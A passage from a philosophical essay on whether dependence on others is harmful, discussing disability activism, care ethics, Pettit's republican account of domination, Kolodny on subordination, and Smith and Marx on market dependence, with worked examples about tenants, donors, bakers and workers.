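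Silvers later gave reliance a larger place in her theory. In 2005 she and the philosopher Leslie Francis proposed to derive principles of justice from practices that help people trust one another, and so make themselves vulnerable to one another. They argued that bargaining over the terms of cooperation takes complex reasoning, but almost anyone can give or withdraw trust. This need not contradict her earlier view, because she had objected to trust as a substitute for equality and now offered it as a way of reaching fair terms. But it is hard to base justice on trust while holding that people who rely on others always end up marginalized.

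### Butler on unbearable dependence

In *Non-violence, Grievability, and the Critique of Individualism*, a lecture at Meiji University, Judith Butler finds a cost of dependence in the feelings of people who cannot do without one another. Butler starts from the infant, who cannot stand or eat without someone else. Adults never entirely leave this condition, since even walking down a street requires a pavement that other people built, but they like to imagine they have. Butler borrows an image from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, in which a small boy delights in seeing himself upright in a mirror and overlooks the mother or baby walker holding him up. Butler thinks philosophers who begin with a "state of nature" populated by adult men who never had parents indulge in much the same fantasy.

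Someone attached to that fantasy may take any reminder of dependence as an insult. Dependence is also frightening, because the people and institutions we need may abandon or exploit us. In *Judith Butler on Rethinking Vulnerability, Violence, Resistance* (2020), an extract from *The Force of Nonviolence*, Butler writes that we depend on others to live but cannot know whether this dependency "is exploitation or love". Butler concludes that a tension between love and hatred runs through all relations of dependency. In a 2017 lecture that van der Weele quotes, Butler describes an "unbearable or non-negotiable dependency" within the social bonds that life requires, and adds that some forms of dependency produce their own aggression. A good provider would presumably not end this aggression, because part of what the dependent person resents is having no choice.

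Butler's remedy is better relationships with others rather than self-sufficiency. A colony or a wife in an exploitative marriage may have every reason to break free, but each will still depend on others afterwards. Butler also does not think that politics can rest on care, because people who imagine themselves as simply caring overlook their own aggression. They would do better to admit it and find ways to express it that injure nobody.

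The argument about aggression has some plausibility for a two-year-old who is furious at the parent putting on his coat, but it is harder to believe of every dependence. The supermarket customer does not seem to hate the supermarket, and if she hates it unconsciously, it is unclear how anyone could find out. Wearing (2022), in *Ontology as a Guide to Politics?*, argues that one of Butler's main arguments for non-violence rests on confusing two uses of "interdependency", one for a condition of all bodily life and the other for particular relationships. The argument about aggression needs the same distinction. Nobody can escape depending on others in general, but people can leave many of the particular people and institutions they depend on, and they probably most resent the ones they cannot leave. If so, a dialysis patient with only one clinic has more to resent than a patient who can choose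 among three, even if her doctors are just as good. That resentment would be a harm of deep dependence, and the supermarket customer might not suffer it at all.

### What the disability movement objects to

Disabled activists have made some of the angriest complaints about dependence. Mike Oliver argued that disabled people's dependency came from social policy, not from the limits on what they could do for themselves. A man who uses a wheelchair depends on someone to carry him into a building that has only steps, but a ramp would end that dependence even though his impairment stayed the same.

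In 1987, the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People objected to the idea that disabled people needed to be "looked after". Its members complained that this view had turned many of them into "passive recipients of a wide range of professional and other interventions". They thought this was good for service providers' careers but bad for disabled people and public finances. Richard Wood, the council's director, later wrote that disabled people wanted choice and control and had never asked for care, which many of them saw as a tool for dominating and managing their lives.

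Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined independence as being able to make one's own decisions, and wrote that it "does not mean doing things physically alone". Campaigners asked for money to hire personal assistants, and the British government set up an Independent Living Fund to provide it. The government expected to spend £5 million on a small number of people. According to Shakespeare, the fund was supporting 18,000 people on a budget of £97 million by the time it was wound up. When Jenny Morris interviewed people who hired their own assistants, she found that they preferred applicants with few qualifications, because nurses and former carers had fixed ideas about how to do things and would not listen.

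People who objected to needing help would be unlikely to campaign for money to hire more of it. A woman who employs her assistants still depends on them to get out of bed, but she decides when she gets up. Much of the disagreement with care ethics is therefore about definitions. Oliver and Wood used "dependency" and "care" for arrangements in which other people are in charge, while Kittay uses "dependency" for the need for help itself.

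But lack of control does not explain everything they said. Sian Vasey, a disabled writer, described her life before she had paid assistants as "a panicky wilderness of stifling dependencies" on nurses, volunteers, family and friends. She concluded that disabled people must be able to pay for help and be independent of those around them. A friend who did exactly as she asked would still have been doing her a favour, and Vasey seems to have minded that too. Similarly, few wheelchair users would accept a porter instead of a ramp at the building with steps, even if he cheerfully carried them in whenever they told him to, because they would have to find him and ask, and he would only be there during working hours.

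### People who cannot direct their own care

Kittay replies that an ideal of making one's own decisions leaves out people who cannot make many. The council's members rejected being looked after, but Kittay notes that some people need it. A movement that wins respect for disabled people by showing that they can run their own lives may leave those who cannot with less respect than before.

Supporters of independent living assume that anyone, whatever their impairment, can make some choices. Shakespeare describes several ways they have devised to help people do so. A trust can act as the legal employer of someone's assistants. Service brokers, who first worked in British Columbia in 1976, help people with learning difficulties decide what they need and spend their own budgets on it. In a "circle of support", relatives and neighbours get to know a person well and speak up for her. People with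 recurring mental illness can carry cards that list whom to contact in a crisis and which drugs to avoid.

These arrangements meet Kittay's objection for people who can form preferences but need help to express or act on them. They meet it less well for Sesha. A trustee can hire and dismiss Sesha's carers, but then decides what Sesha would want, and she depends on the trustee to get it right. Good care for her has to include much of what the movement meant to escape, such as other people judging what is good for her.

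### The invisible assistant

Kittay's other reply concerns the assistants. Campaigners often described an assistant as something like a prosthesis that lets a disabled person act for herself. Kittay, citing the sociologist Lynn May Rivas, suspects that calling the disabled employer "independent" makes people overlook the assistant. To credit the employer with cooking dinner, they must ignore the woman who chopped the onions. When Heumann says that independence is a matter of the mind, Kittay asks about those who do the washing, dressing and toileting, whom the philosopher Annette Baier called the "moral proletariat".

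Shakespeare, who supports independent living, notes that 55 per cent of employed women in London worked in personal service in 1861. When he wrote, British law still classed home assistants as domestic servants and excluded them from limits on working hours. Most had no job security or pension. He had heard of employers who treated their assistants badly, and he thought this was a real danger in work that goes on largely out of sight.

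The movement answers that assistants should be employees with proper wages. Shakespeare reports that most disabled employers paid rather more than the minimum wage, and that the relationships he had seen usually involved equal status and mutual respect. One might add that the unpaid wife or mother who would otherwise do the work is even less visible than a paid assistant, and cannot resign. The problem is also not limited to disabled people. Nobody calls a company director dependent when he takes the credit for letters that his secretary wrote.

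These answers show that hiring assistants need not exploit them. They don't justify the word "independence", which still encourages people to overlook whoever does the work, as it did when it described gentlemen with servants. Shakespeare himself would replace it with "negotiated autonomy", on the grounds that everyone relies on others. That phrase at least implies that another person is involved and has a say in the terms.

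### What good help still costs

Vasey greatly preferred having paid assistants to her earlier life, but she still found the arrangements hard work. She needed a rota of people for mornings, evenings and the hours between, holidays were difficult, and she doubted that she could move to another area. Shakespeare mentions others who had secured their payments, an accessible home and good assistants, but could not take a job in another town without losing them. In some cities the same few assistants worked for several disabled people who knew one another, so gossip was hard to prevent. Better policy could ease most of these problems, for instance by letting people keep their funding when they move.

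It could do less about a difficulty that Kate Cooney described in 1991. "Your carer has to run parts of your body for you," she wrote. Insisting that everything be done exactly as she would have done it would be ridiculously demanding, but it still hurt to let go. Her complaint isn't about being overruled. People who rely on someone else's hands must explain preferences that people who dress themselves never have to put into words, such as how they like their collar, or put up with the difference. They do so dozens of times a day, even if the helper is patient and they can dismiss her.

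This is the best evidence that dependence always has a cost, because it arises from the helper being another person, with her own habits and idea of how a collar should sit. The supermarket customer gives up very little by eating the bread the shop bakes. The dialysis patient has to fit her week around the hospital's appointments, and a choice of three clinics would probably make that easier. But doing without help also has drawbacks, as Irving Zola found from getting around under his own power.

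## The case that the harm is subjection to unchecked power

Disabled people who employ their own assistants can dismiss one whose manner they can't stand. A Roman slave had no such power over his master, and he remained a slave however kind the master was. Roman writers called his position *dominatio*, and thought a man could be in it without ever being hit. They contrasted him with the *liber*, or free person, whom the law protected in doing as he liked in a standard range of matters, whatever anyone else wanted. A slave with an indulgent master might do many of the same things, but only while the master allowed it.

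The historian Quentin Skinner traced this idea of freedom from Rome into early modern Europe, and the philosopher Philip Pettit built a modern political theory on it. Its supporters call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, though Skinner stresses that others held it too. In the eighteenth century Richard Price, a minister who supported the American Revolution, wrote that people under the power of masters were not free, however kindly and fairly their masters treated them.

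Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that the slave lacks "independency" of another's will. He avoids "independence" because it suggests independence of all contingencies, which he equates with self-sufficiency. A person can have either independency or self-sufficiency without the other. A woman who needs help to get out of bed has independency if the law secures her assistants and her income. A hermit who grows all his own food on land that a lord may take back tomorrow is self-sufficient but has no independency. Independency is also not quite the same as self-determination. An indulgent master's slave may in practice decide how he spends each day, but he lacks independency because he cannot stop his master from changing the arrangement.

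### Interference, domination and the eyeball test

On Pettit's definition, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A landlord who wanted to stop a tenant from voting could lock him in, threaten to double the rent if he voted, or tell him the wrong date. Someone dominates another person in a choice if he has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if he never uses that power. Republican theorists often call such power arbitrary, but Pettit means only that it is unchecked, so someone can have arbitrary power and use it for excellent reasons.

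Pettit describes an employer who can sack employees for speaking for or against the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. The employees have latitude, he says, but not liberty, because they speak only with the employer's permission. The supermarket customer who lives in fear of her own manager is in much the same position, and would be even if he were easy-going and she didn't fear him. Isaiah Berlin had described a free choice as one in which every door is open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close a door if he felt like it.

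Domination is worse when the powerful person can interfere with little effort or penalty, when he could do serious harm, and when his advantage lasts. A mugger has his victim at his mercy for a few minutes, but a husband whose society gives him authority over his wife may have her at his mercy for life.

Many powers of this kind are too trivial to complain about. A stranger who reaches a café first can take the last free table, but that does not make him a master. Pettit therefore says that domination is clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. A basic liberty must also be one that everyone can exercise at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes.

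Pettit uses the eyeball test to decide how much protection these liberties need. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of another's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a timid person with secure rights passes it and a defiant slave fails it. It doesn't require complete protection, since social norms or the prospect of disgrace may be enough to restrain a powerful neighbour. It doesn't require equal wealth either. Pettit notes that everyone may have the same secure freedom to travel even if only some can afford a private yacht.

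The eyeball test applies to relations between citizens. For the power of the state, Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". People who lose out from a public decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think they were just unlucky and that the decision did not depend on officials' hostility or indifference to them. The test suits the dialysis patient with only one hospital. Suppose the hospital moves her session to six in the morning. If it draws up the rota by rules that apply to every patient, hears her appeal and has an accountable board, she has had bad luck. If a manager could move her because she complained about the food, he dominates her, even if he would never do so. Deep dependence makes the possible harm greater when such checks are missing, but it isn't itself domination. Nor is it domination when a flood closes the unit or a helper fastens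 a collar badly, so republicans can acknowledge those harms.

### Dependence on things, on men and on the cost of leaving

Jean-Jacques Rousseau traced the harm to dependence on people in general. In *Emile* (1762) he distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature and does not damage freedom, from dependence on men, which comes from society and corrupts both master and slave. His remedy was to replace dependence on individual men with dependence on law. If laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, he thought, depending on other people would become like depending on things.

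Rousseau did not expect mutual need to solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, he held that in an unequal society subordinates need their superiors for the means of life, while superiors need subordinates for their labour and for the recognition they crave. Both therefore have an incentive to hide what they think, and the superior can't enjoy the admiration he receives.

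Rousseau's contrast explains why Kittay's comparison with air falls short, but taken literally it would make too much dependence harmful. Supermarket customers and people who post letters also depend on men. Pettit objects to dependence on other people only where nothing checks how they can use their power. He and Rousseau agree that law is the main remedy.

Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often worked with Pettit, treats dependence as one part of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes his early account, on which one person dominates another if the weaker cannot easily leave the relationship, the stronger has more power within it, and no effective rules limit how he uses that power. Lovett measures dependence by how much the weaker person would lose by leaving. Suppose an employee on £2,000 a month would need three months to find another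 job, which would pay £100 a month less. Over two years, she would lose £6,000 while out of work and £2,100 in lower pay, or £8,100 in total. A colleague who could start an equally good job immediately would lose nothing. The employer can sack either of them, but he can impose up to about £8,100 worth of unpaid overtime and other mistreatment on the first before she would be better off leaving, and almost none on the second.

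On this account, the servant's harm needs both deep dependence and unchecked power, though the two may not be fully separate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one person's power over another may simply consist in controlling something the other can't get elsewhere. In that case, the difficulty of leaving and the imbalance of power are the same thing. Lovett has also dropped the requirement that power be unequal, persuaded by Andreas Schmidt, who imagined two equally fast gunslingers, each able to kill the other at any moment. If they dominate each other, as Schmidt thinks, then making dependence mutual doesn't always make it safe.

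Lovett and Pettit disagree about what counts as a check. Lovett imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. He argued that its subjects would then suffer less domination, although the rules still favoured the rulers. Pettit requires that the people subject to a power share control over it. For example, a benefits office might have harsh rules that it publishes and always follows. Claimants can predict how the office will treat them, which helps them a good deal, and on Lovett's early view this reduces their domination. On Pettit's view they remain dominated unless they and other citizens can contest the rules and remove the people who make them.

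### When a benefactor stops giving

Gifts are harder for republicans to deal with than jobs or marriages. Someone who stops giving doesn't seem to interfere with anybody, since he is only keeping his own money. If domination is the power to interfere at will, it is unclear that a benefactor dominates anyone merely because he can stop giving whenever he likes.

Suppose a businessman has given a widow £400 a month towards her rent for three years, without signing anything. She could not keep her flat without his money, and she is thinking of speaking at a council meeting against a hotel he wants to build.

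We might judge his power by comparing her options with those she had before. Last month she could speak at the meeting and keep her flat. If he stopped paying because she spoke, he would replace that option with a worse one, speaking and losing the flat, just as a fine would attach a penalty to speaking. By that standard, his power to stop paying is a power to interfere with her choice. Since nothing checks that power, he already dominates her, even if he would willingly keep paying whatever she said about the hotel.

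We might instead judge it by what he owes her, which we can suppose is nothing. If he stops paying, she will still be entitled to speak and to pay her own rent if she can, as she always was. He would be ending an extra benefit, so by this standard he has no power to interfere and does not dominate her. Yet the widow has the same £400 and the same reason to keep quiet on either verdict.

Neither baseline works in every case. If we go by what people had before, a man who lends his friends a holiday cottage every summer would be interfering with them if he kept it for himself one year. We would also overlook a hospital clerk's power to refuse a newly ill patient her first treatment, because the patient has never had any. Going by what people are owed handles both cases, but then we need a theory of what people owe one another before we can tell who is dominated. What people are owed also can't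 depend only on the law. Otherwise, a master whose slaves had no legal right to food would not be interfering with them by starving them.

Pettit seems to accept the second baseline, even though he wants a definition that doesn't depend on moral judgements and so has reason to avoid it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that interference consists of either invading someone's body or property or leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. Pettit says in a footnote that this is not very different from his own view. He also says that a state that refuses entry to foreigners does not dominate them in any straightforward sense, which suggests that he doesn't count every refusal of a benefit as interference.

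Pettit's remarks about offers point towards a different baseline. He says that if the businessman offers the widow money to stay silent and she can reject it, the businessman has only added an option. An offer she could not reject would reduce her freedom as a penalty does, however welcome it was. Pettit doesn't explain in these remarks when an offer is non-rejectable. If being too desperate to refuse is enough, then whether the offer reduces the widow's freedom depends on how badly she needs the money. But he may only mean a gift that she has no way of declining.

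Lovett does base his answer on need. Taylor, in *Donation without Domination*, quotes him as arguing that meeting basic needs is not optional, so depending on someone who can arbitrarily withhold what one needs "amounts to domination". This covers the widow's rent and the new patient's treatment, but not the cottage. But if a thousand rich people could each pay the widow's rent, who dominates her? Pettit, whom Taylor also quotes, allows that a person with enough benefactors to choose from may not depend on the goodwill of any particular one.

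Pettit also has an argument that doesn't depend on which baseline we choose. In a passage of *Republicanism* (1997) that Taylor quotes, he says that someone in desperate need of a particular benefactor will not complain about the benefactor's petty interference, and will try to placate him, whatever it takes. Suppose the businessman lets himself into the widow's flat to see whether she is keeping it clean. This is illegal, and it is interference on any baseline, but she needs the £400 too much to risk losing it by calling the police, so the law doesn't protect her.

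This argument works well for a landlord or a rich relative, but less well for a donor abroad who pays by standing order, because he has few chances to interfere in other ways. To say that he too dominates the widow, republicans have to add a claim about need or entitlement to their definition of interference. Their view then comes close to Goodin's worry about discretionary control.

### Kolodny on inferiority

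In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that republicans misunderstand what is wrong with slavery and similar relationships. He thinks the evil is subordination, or standing in a relation of inferiority to another person, and suggests that our distaste for it descends from the pecking orders of other social animals.

Pettit lists three ways in which subordination differs from domination. One is that subordination has more sources, since a person can be inferior without being in anyone's power. For example, the council may ignore her letters but mend the road after one telephone call from her neighbour, or people may show him more respect for no good reason.

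On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, subordination is also subjective, because one person subordinates another only if the weaker person registers the difference in power. Domination doesn't require this, since a slave who doesn't know he has a master is still dominated. The weaker person can register the difference because the stronger person uses his power or welcomes having it, or because the weaker person submits to it. Submission includes fearing the power and being grateful that its owner has used it kindly or has not used it.

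Domination and subordination are also objectionable under different conditions. Domination is clearly bad when it affects basic liberties, and subordination is when nothing "tempers" it. Subordination can be tempered by being brief, narrow in scope, easy to escape or part of a deeper relationship of equals. A referee, for example, has a good deal of authority over a footballer, but only on the pitch and for ninety minutes. Kolodny adds that only individuals can be anyone's superior. He thinks ranking a person below a corporation or a state is a kind of category mistake, although she may be inferior to the officials who run it.

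Pettit replies that slaves and servants complain mainly of being at someone's mercy, and he adds that their low rank usually follows from that. He also quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who observes that slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons, so it is no surprise that both theories can explain why they are wrong.

Pettit's main example is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her by law and custom. Pettit argues that if subordination were the problem, it would be enough for Torvald to mean well and perhaps regret his power, and the law would not need to change. This argument seems too quick, because Nora's gratitude to Torvald for not using his power would count as submission by the criteria Pettit himself reports. Torvald's goodwill alone would therefore not end her inferiority, and might even increase it by giving her more to be grateful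 for. Nora would also have to stop feeling grateful or afraid.

Pettit's better objection is that if weaker people can help to end their own subordination by defying the strong, they may seem partly to blame when they don't. Nora would then have a duty to be indifferent to a man who can take away her home. Changing the law would protect her whatever either of them felt.

### A generous donor who answers to nobody

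Taylor gives the real example of Pullman, Illinois, a town that the industrialist George Pullman built for his workers in the early 1880s. The workers had indoor plumbing, gas, smallpox vaccination, free schools and an artificial lake, and lived far better than most working-class families of the time. Pullman also banned alcohol, inspected their homes for cleanliness and restricted what they could say and print. He allowed one church, which he owned, and set the rent so high that it stood empty most of the time. He kept other charities out of the town, and Taylor thinks he did this to protect his power over the workers.

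Pullman is easy to condemn on both theories, because he used his power. A better-behaved donor would be a harder test. Suppose a billionaire pays for a remote town's only clinic and its school. She makes no demands and has never criticised anyone, but she answers to nobody and could stop paying tomorrow. Republicans apply their theory to modern philanthropy too. For example, *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination* (Blunt, 2022) applies it to a foundation that gives across borders.

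If we judge her power by what the residents need, she dominates them, because their health and their children's schooling depend on her continued goodwill. Kolodny would probably object too, because the residents are grateful to someone who has far more power than they do and whose power they cannot easily escape. The two views reach different verdicts when the details of the case change.

| Change to the case | Domination | Subordination |
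|---|---|---|
| The residents don't know that anyone could stop the money | Yes | No, because nobody registers her power |
| They feel neither fear nor gratitude, and she takes no satisfaction in her power | Yes | No, unless paying the bills already counts as using it |
| A foundation pays instead of the billionaire | Yes, by the foundation | Not by the foundation, though perhaps by the people who run it |
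| She gives the money irrevocably to a trust that the residents control, but they still treat her as the town's great lady | No | Perhaps, because of her higher standing |

The foundation example supports Pettit's theory, because a mother whose child needs the clinic has the same reason to worry whether one woman or a committee of twelve can close it, and she may have no idea who sits on the committee. The trust example is better evidence for Kolodny's theory. Residents who stand aside for the billionaire in the street and laugh at her jokes may have a complaint even though she can no longer harm them. Pettit says that deferring to someone because you want their affection or patronage doesn't show domination. The woman in an earlier example who never asked her neighbour to drive her to the shops on Thursdays was deferring in this way, so his theory hardly explains her complaint. Kolodny's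 explains it only if the two are not otherwise equals.

The two views also suggest different remedies. Kolodny's leaves more room for the billionaire to improve matters through her own conduct, by taking no pride in her position and using it only for good reasons. Pettit's requires something that binds her, such as the trust or an enforceable contract. Binding her is safer for the town, because her good conduct would not protect the residents if she changed her mind, or died and left her fortune to an heir who disliked them.

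### Is a mere possibility of interference a harm?

If the billionaire never stops paying, it may seem odd to say that she has harmed anyone. Kolodny calls republicans "possibilists" because they seem to complain that a person treats you badly in some imaginable world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives further examples. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, a gifted talker could persuade gullible people to part with their savings, and a devoted carer could hurt the person she looks after. Any crowd of strangers could gang up on a passer-by. If all of them dominate others, everyone is dominated all the time, and there is little point in complaining about it.

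Pettit answers by distinguishing the possibility that someone will one day gain power over you from the possibility that someone who already has that power will use it. Only the second is domination. The strangers in the street have no common plan and no reason to expect one another's support, so as a group they have no power to use. But hostile racists who fill a café dominate a black customer if each of them knows that the rest would back him if he told the customer to get out, even if they let the customer finish his coffee.

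Law and custom deal with many of the other examples. The giant can't attack his neighbours with impunity because he would face arrest for assault, and republicans care about what people can do without serious risk of punishment. This reply also helps with the carer, if somebody would notice the abuse and act on it. Republicans take probability into account too. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a reply to the political theorist Thomas Simpson, Lovett and Pettit say that institutions should make freedom from domination as probable as possible.

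Ian Shapiro gives a more troublesome example, in which a playground bully could beat up any smaller child but only ever picks on black children. He seems to dominate the black children and not the white children, although he has the same power over both. Republicans can reply that the white children are also in his power but are much less likely to suffer from it. Pettit holds that another person's power is concerning in itself, in addition to how likely they are to use it.

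We can test this by comparing two tenants who are equally likely to lose their homes. Suppose that one has a secure lease and a one in 10,000 chance of losing her home to a fire this year. The other has a fireproof house but no lease, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that her kind landlord will evict her. The second tenant has to keep her landlord happy, so she may think twice before asking him to mend the boiler. The first doesn't have this worry, because annoying her landlord wouldn't make a fire more likely.

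Having to keep a powerful person happy is a burden even if it works. Victoria Costa, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if domination required actual or attempted interference, women who avoided interference by "seduction, ingratiation, [or] avoidance" would not be dominated. Berlin argued similarly, as Pettit explains, that if freedom meant only that nobody blocks what you want to do, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. It would be just as strange if a slave could free himself by learning to charm his master.

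The argument is weaker if charming the landlord would make no difference. Suppose the second tenant doesn't know that she has no lease, and nothing she does could affect whether her landlord evicts her. She has no one to placate, and her risk is the same as the first tenant's. Republicans will say that she still lives in her home by his permission. *Domination and Freedom*, an article on the republican view, offers a weaker description that may suit her case, on which a master's benevolence affects the quality of a slave's freedom but not its quantity. But someone who thinks that a thing harms a person only if it affects her life or puts her at risk will see no harm in this. Few dependent people are in her position, since most know who could withdraw what they need and have some reason to stay on good terms with that person.

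## Distant providers: does spreading dependence make it safe?

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith explained why lords in countries with little trade could command so many men. A lord whose land grew more food than his household could eat had nothing to exchange the surplus for, so he used it to feed other people, a thousand of them if there was enough. They had nothing to give him in return, so they had to obey him. His tenants were in the same position. In the Scottish Highlands, Smith wrote, a family could rent enough land to live on for half a crown or a lamb, but only while the lord was pleased with them. Cameron of Lochiel, whose rents never came to more than £500 a year, took 800 of his people into the rebellion of 1745.

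Trade gave such lords something to buy. Smith says that they spent the upkeep of a thousand men on trinkets such as diamond buckles, and so lost their authority over the men. A rich man's spending still helped to feed a great many people, but now through shops and workshops, and he supplied perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of what each of them lived on. A tradesman has a hundred or a thousand customers, and though he is obliged to them all, he is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Smith thought that bringing order and freeing people from servile dependence were the most important effects of commerce, and that neither the vain lords nor the merchants had intended them.

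The tradesman is no more self-sufficient than the lord's retainer was, and he probably relies on more people, but none of them can do much to him on their own. The same is true of the distant farmers whom Kittay contrasted with carers. Food reaches the eater through a middleman, but Kittay points out that care has middlemen too, who decide whether a person gets help and what kind. A shopper who dislikes one middleman can buy her potatoes from another, and neither will ask why she wants them. But if only one office pays for care in a disabled woman's district, she has to tell it a good deal about her life, and she can't take her case to another office.

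### Three protections that can come apart

The shopper and the tradesman have three protections that the retainer lacked: they have many providers, they can easily leave any one of them, and their providers need them in return. A competitive market usually supplies all three at once, so they are easy to mistake for a single protection.

A homeowner in a town with ten mortgage lenders is still stuck with one of them for five years if her contract charges a large penalty for leaving before then. Leaving can also be easy where providers are few. Elliott (2000), in *Adam Smith's Conceptualization of Power, Markets, and Politics*, describes Smith's account of the American colonies, where land cost so little that a hired labourer could soon leave his master and farm for himself, without needing a second master to go to. Smith thought this obliged colonial employers to pay high wages and to treat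 free workers more humanely than workers were treated in Europe, where land was scarce and expensive. He excluded enslaved workers from this claim because they could not leave.

A tenant farmer who pays a full rent has only one landlord and would find moving expensive, but his landlord needs the rent. Smith wrote that such a tenant would risk neither his life nor his fortune in the landlord's service. If the tenant also had a long lease, Smith considered him altogether independent, since the landlord could demand nothing beyond what the lease or the law required. The lease depends on courts to enforce it, so even in Smith's history trade did not free people by itself.

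For any one person, the provider's need for customers is often the weakest protection. A supermarket with 20,000 regular customers who spend the same amount loses 0.005 per cent of its sales when one of them leaves. A tradesman with many customers does not depend on any one of them, so no single customer can discipline him by going elsewhere. The shopper gets decent bread because the shop bakes the same bread for everybody, and bad bread would drive away thousands. If the shop could recognise her and charge only her more, or turn only her away, the others might never notice, and she would have to rely on other shops.

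### When a thousand customers count as one

Suppose a baker earns £30,000 a year from 1,000 customers who each spend the same amount. If one of them stops coming because she dislikes his politics, he loses £30 a year, or 0.1 per cent of his income. If he replaces her within a month, he loses at most £2.50. A second baker earns the same £30,000 from a duke, his only customer. He would lose all of it if the duke stopped buying from him, so he has to take the duke's politics into account.

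Most businesses fall somewhere between the two. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each customer's share of sales and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum gives the effective number of customers, which is how many equal customers would produce the same concentration. If a hotel buys half the baker's bread and 500 people share the other half equally, the sum is 0.5² + 500 × 0.001², or 0.2505. The baker's income is therefore about as concentrated as if he had four equal customers, although he has 501.

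| How the baker is paid | Most that one party can cut off | Effective number of parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal customers, in cash | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| A hotel buys half and 500 people share the rest, in cash | 50% | About 4 |
| One patron, in cash | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 equal customers, all through one card network | 100% | 1 |

In the last case, all 1,000 customers still want his bread, but the company that runs the card network could ruin him on its own by closing his account. If two networks carried 70 and 30 per cent of the payments, the effective number of networks would be 1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 1.7. We have to count providers at the stage of supply where there are fewest. A firm that buys from three AI companies has the same problem if all three rent their computers from a fourth.

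The calculation assumes that nobody can bypass the network. If the customers all had cash and didn't mind using it, the baker would lose only a few sales and some time. The calculation also assumes that customers decide independently. Smith doubted that sellers did, and Elliott quotes his remark that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for amusement, without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public". If a hundred bakers agree on a price, anyone who needs bread is no better off than if there were only one baker.

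An employer can also turn many providers back into one. In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, the political theorist Alex Gourevitch (2015) describes sugar plantations in Louisiana in 1887 that paid their workers, most of them black, 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets. The workers could spend the tickets only at overpriced plantation stores. Gourevitch says the sole purpose of such tickets was to tie workers to one employer. One worker said their effect was to "make you a slave". Workers paid with a half-dollar coin could have spent it in any shop in the state, or on a journey to look for other work.

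### Free to leave any employer, but not all of them

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, Karl Marx wrote that someone with money carries his social power "in his pocket". He accepted much of Smith's history, in which money had dissolved the ties of personal dependence between lords and serfs. But he thought "personal independence founded on objective dependence" had replaced those ties, and that people who had once depended on each other were now "ruled by abstractions". A weaver no longer has a lord, but he can eat only if strangers buy his cloth, at a price that neither he nor they control. People in this position seem independent of one another, but Marx thought it more accurate to call them indifferent.

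Marx called the market connection preferable to ties of blood or of master and servant, and thought it ridiculous to yearn for an earlier way of life. But he objected that the market frees people only as individuals. A particular weaver may get rich and escape, but weavers as a group can't escape without changing the system. *Wage Labour and Capital* makes the same point about jobs. A slave belongs to one owner and a serf to one estate, while a wage worker can leave any employer as often as he likes. But he cannot leave "the whole class of buyers" without giving up his living.

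Smith would say that the worker has thousands of possible employers, and Marx would say that he still has to work for one of them. Both are right, just as a supermarket customer depends little on any one shop but deeply on the food system. Smith's own account hints at the problem, because when lords began to spend their rents on themselves, they dismissed their retainers and cleared tenants they no longer needed off the land. Those people no longer had to obey a lord, but they had to find someone who would pay them.

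The Knights of Labor, who organised the Louisiana sugar workers and were the largest workers' organisation in nineteenth-century America, objected to wage labour itself. According to Gourevitch, they regarded it as different from slavery but still dependent labour, in which one person worked under another's will. They wanted workers to own and manage their workplaces together. Gourevitch calls such people labor republicans and has revived their argument. As *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* summarises it, workers in capitalist societies can quit, take a complaint to a tribunal and, in democracies, vote, but they have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour to some capitalist because they don't control the means of production.

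This matters even if a worker can easily leave each particular employer, because how easily she can leave depends on the state of the whole market. The employee on £2,000 a month in the earlier example would need three months to find another job at £100 a month less, so she would lose £8,100 over two years by leaving. If a recession tripled the time she needed, she would lose £18,000 while out of work and £1,500 in lower pay over the remaining 15 months, or £19,500 in total. Her employer would have done nothing, and might not even have noticed, but he and every other employer in the region could now impose more than twice as much on a worker in her position before she would be better off leaving.

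Some republicans would answer with a basic income, which the state would pay to everyone whether or not they worked. It would not reduce the £19,500, because she would receive it in or out of work, but she could afford to eat while she looked for another job. If it were high enough to live on indefinitely, she could leave the whole class of employers, and Marx's point would no longer apply to her. *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (Gourevitch, 2013) argues that a secure ability to leave is still not enough, because this answer lacks an adequate idea of structural domination. The objection is strong against an income that only supports people between jobs, but weaker against one that would let them refuse every job on offer, since those who took a job would then be choosing to work under a boss. They might still want a vote in the workplace, but they would no longer have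 to work without one in order to eat.

Llaguno gives a reason to doubt that leaving work would end a person's dependence on it. She imagines Gerard, who lost his job in an economic crisis, is now too old to find another easily, and lives on state benefits. No employer has power over him. But the state funds his benefits from an economy that runs on profit, so they are at risk if investment dries up. A basic income would face the same risk.

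### Does the harm need someone who causes it?

On Pettit's definition, domination requires someone with the power to interfere more or less at will. A market has no will, so republicans must either find a person behind it or say that it dominates nobody.

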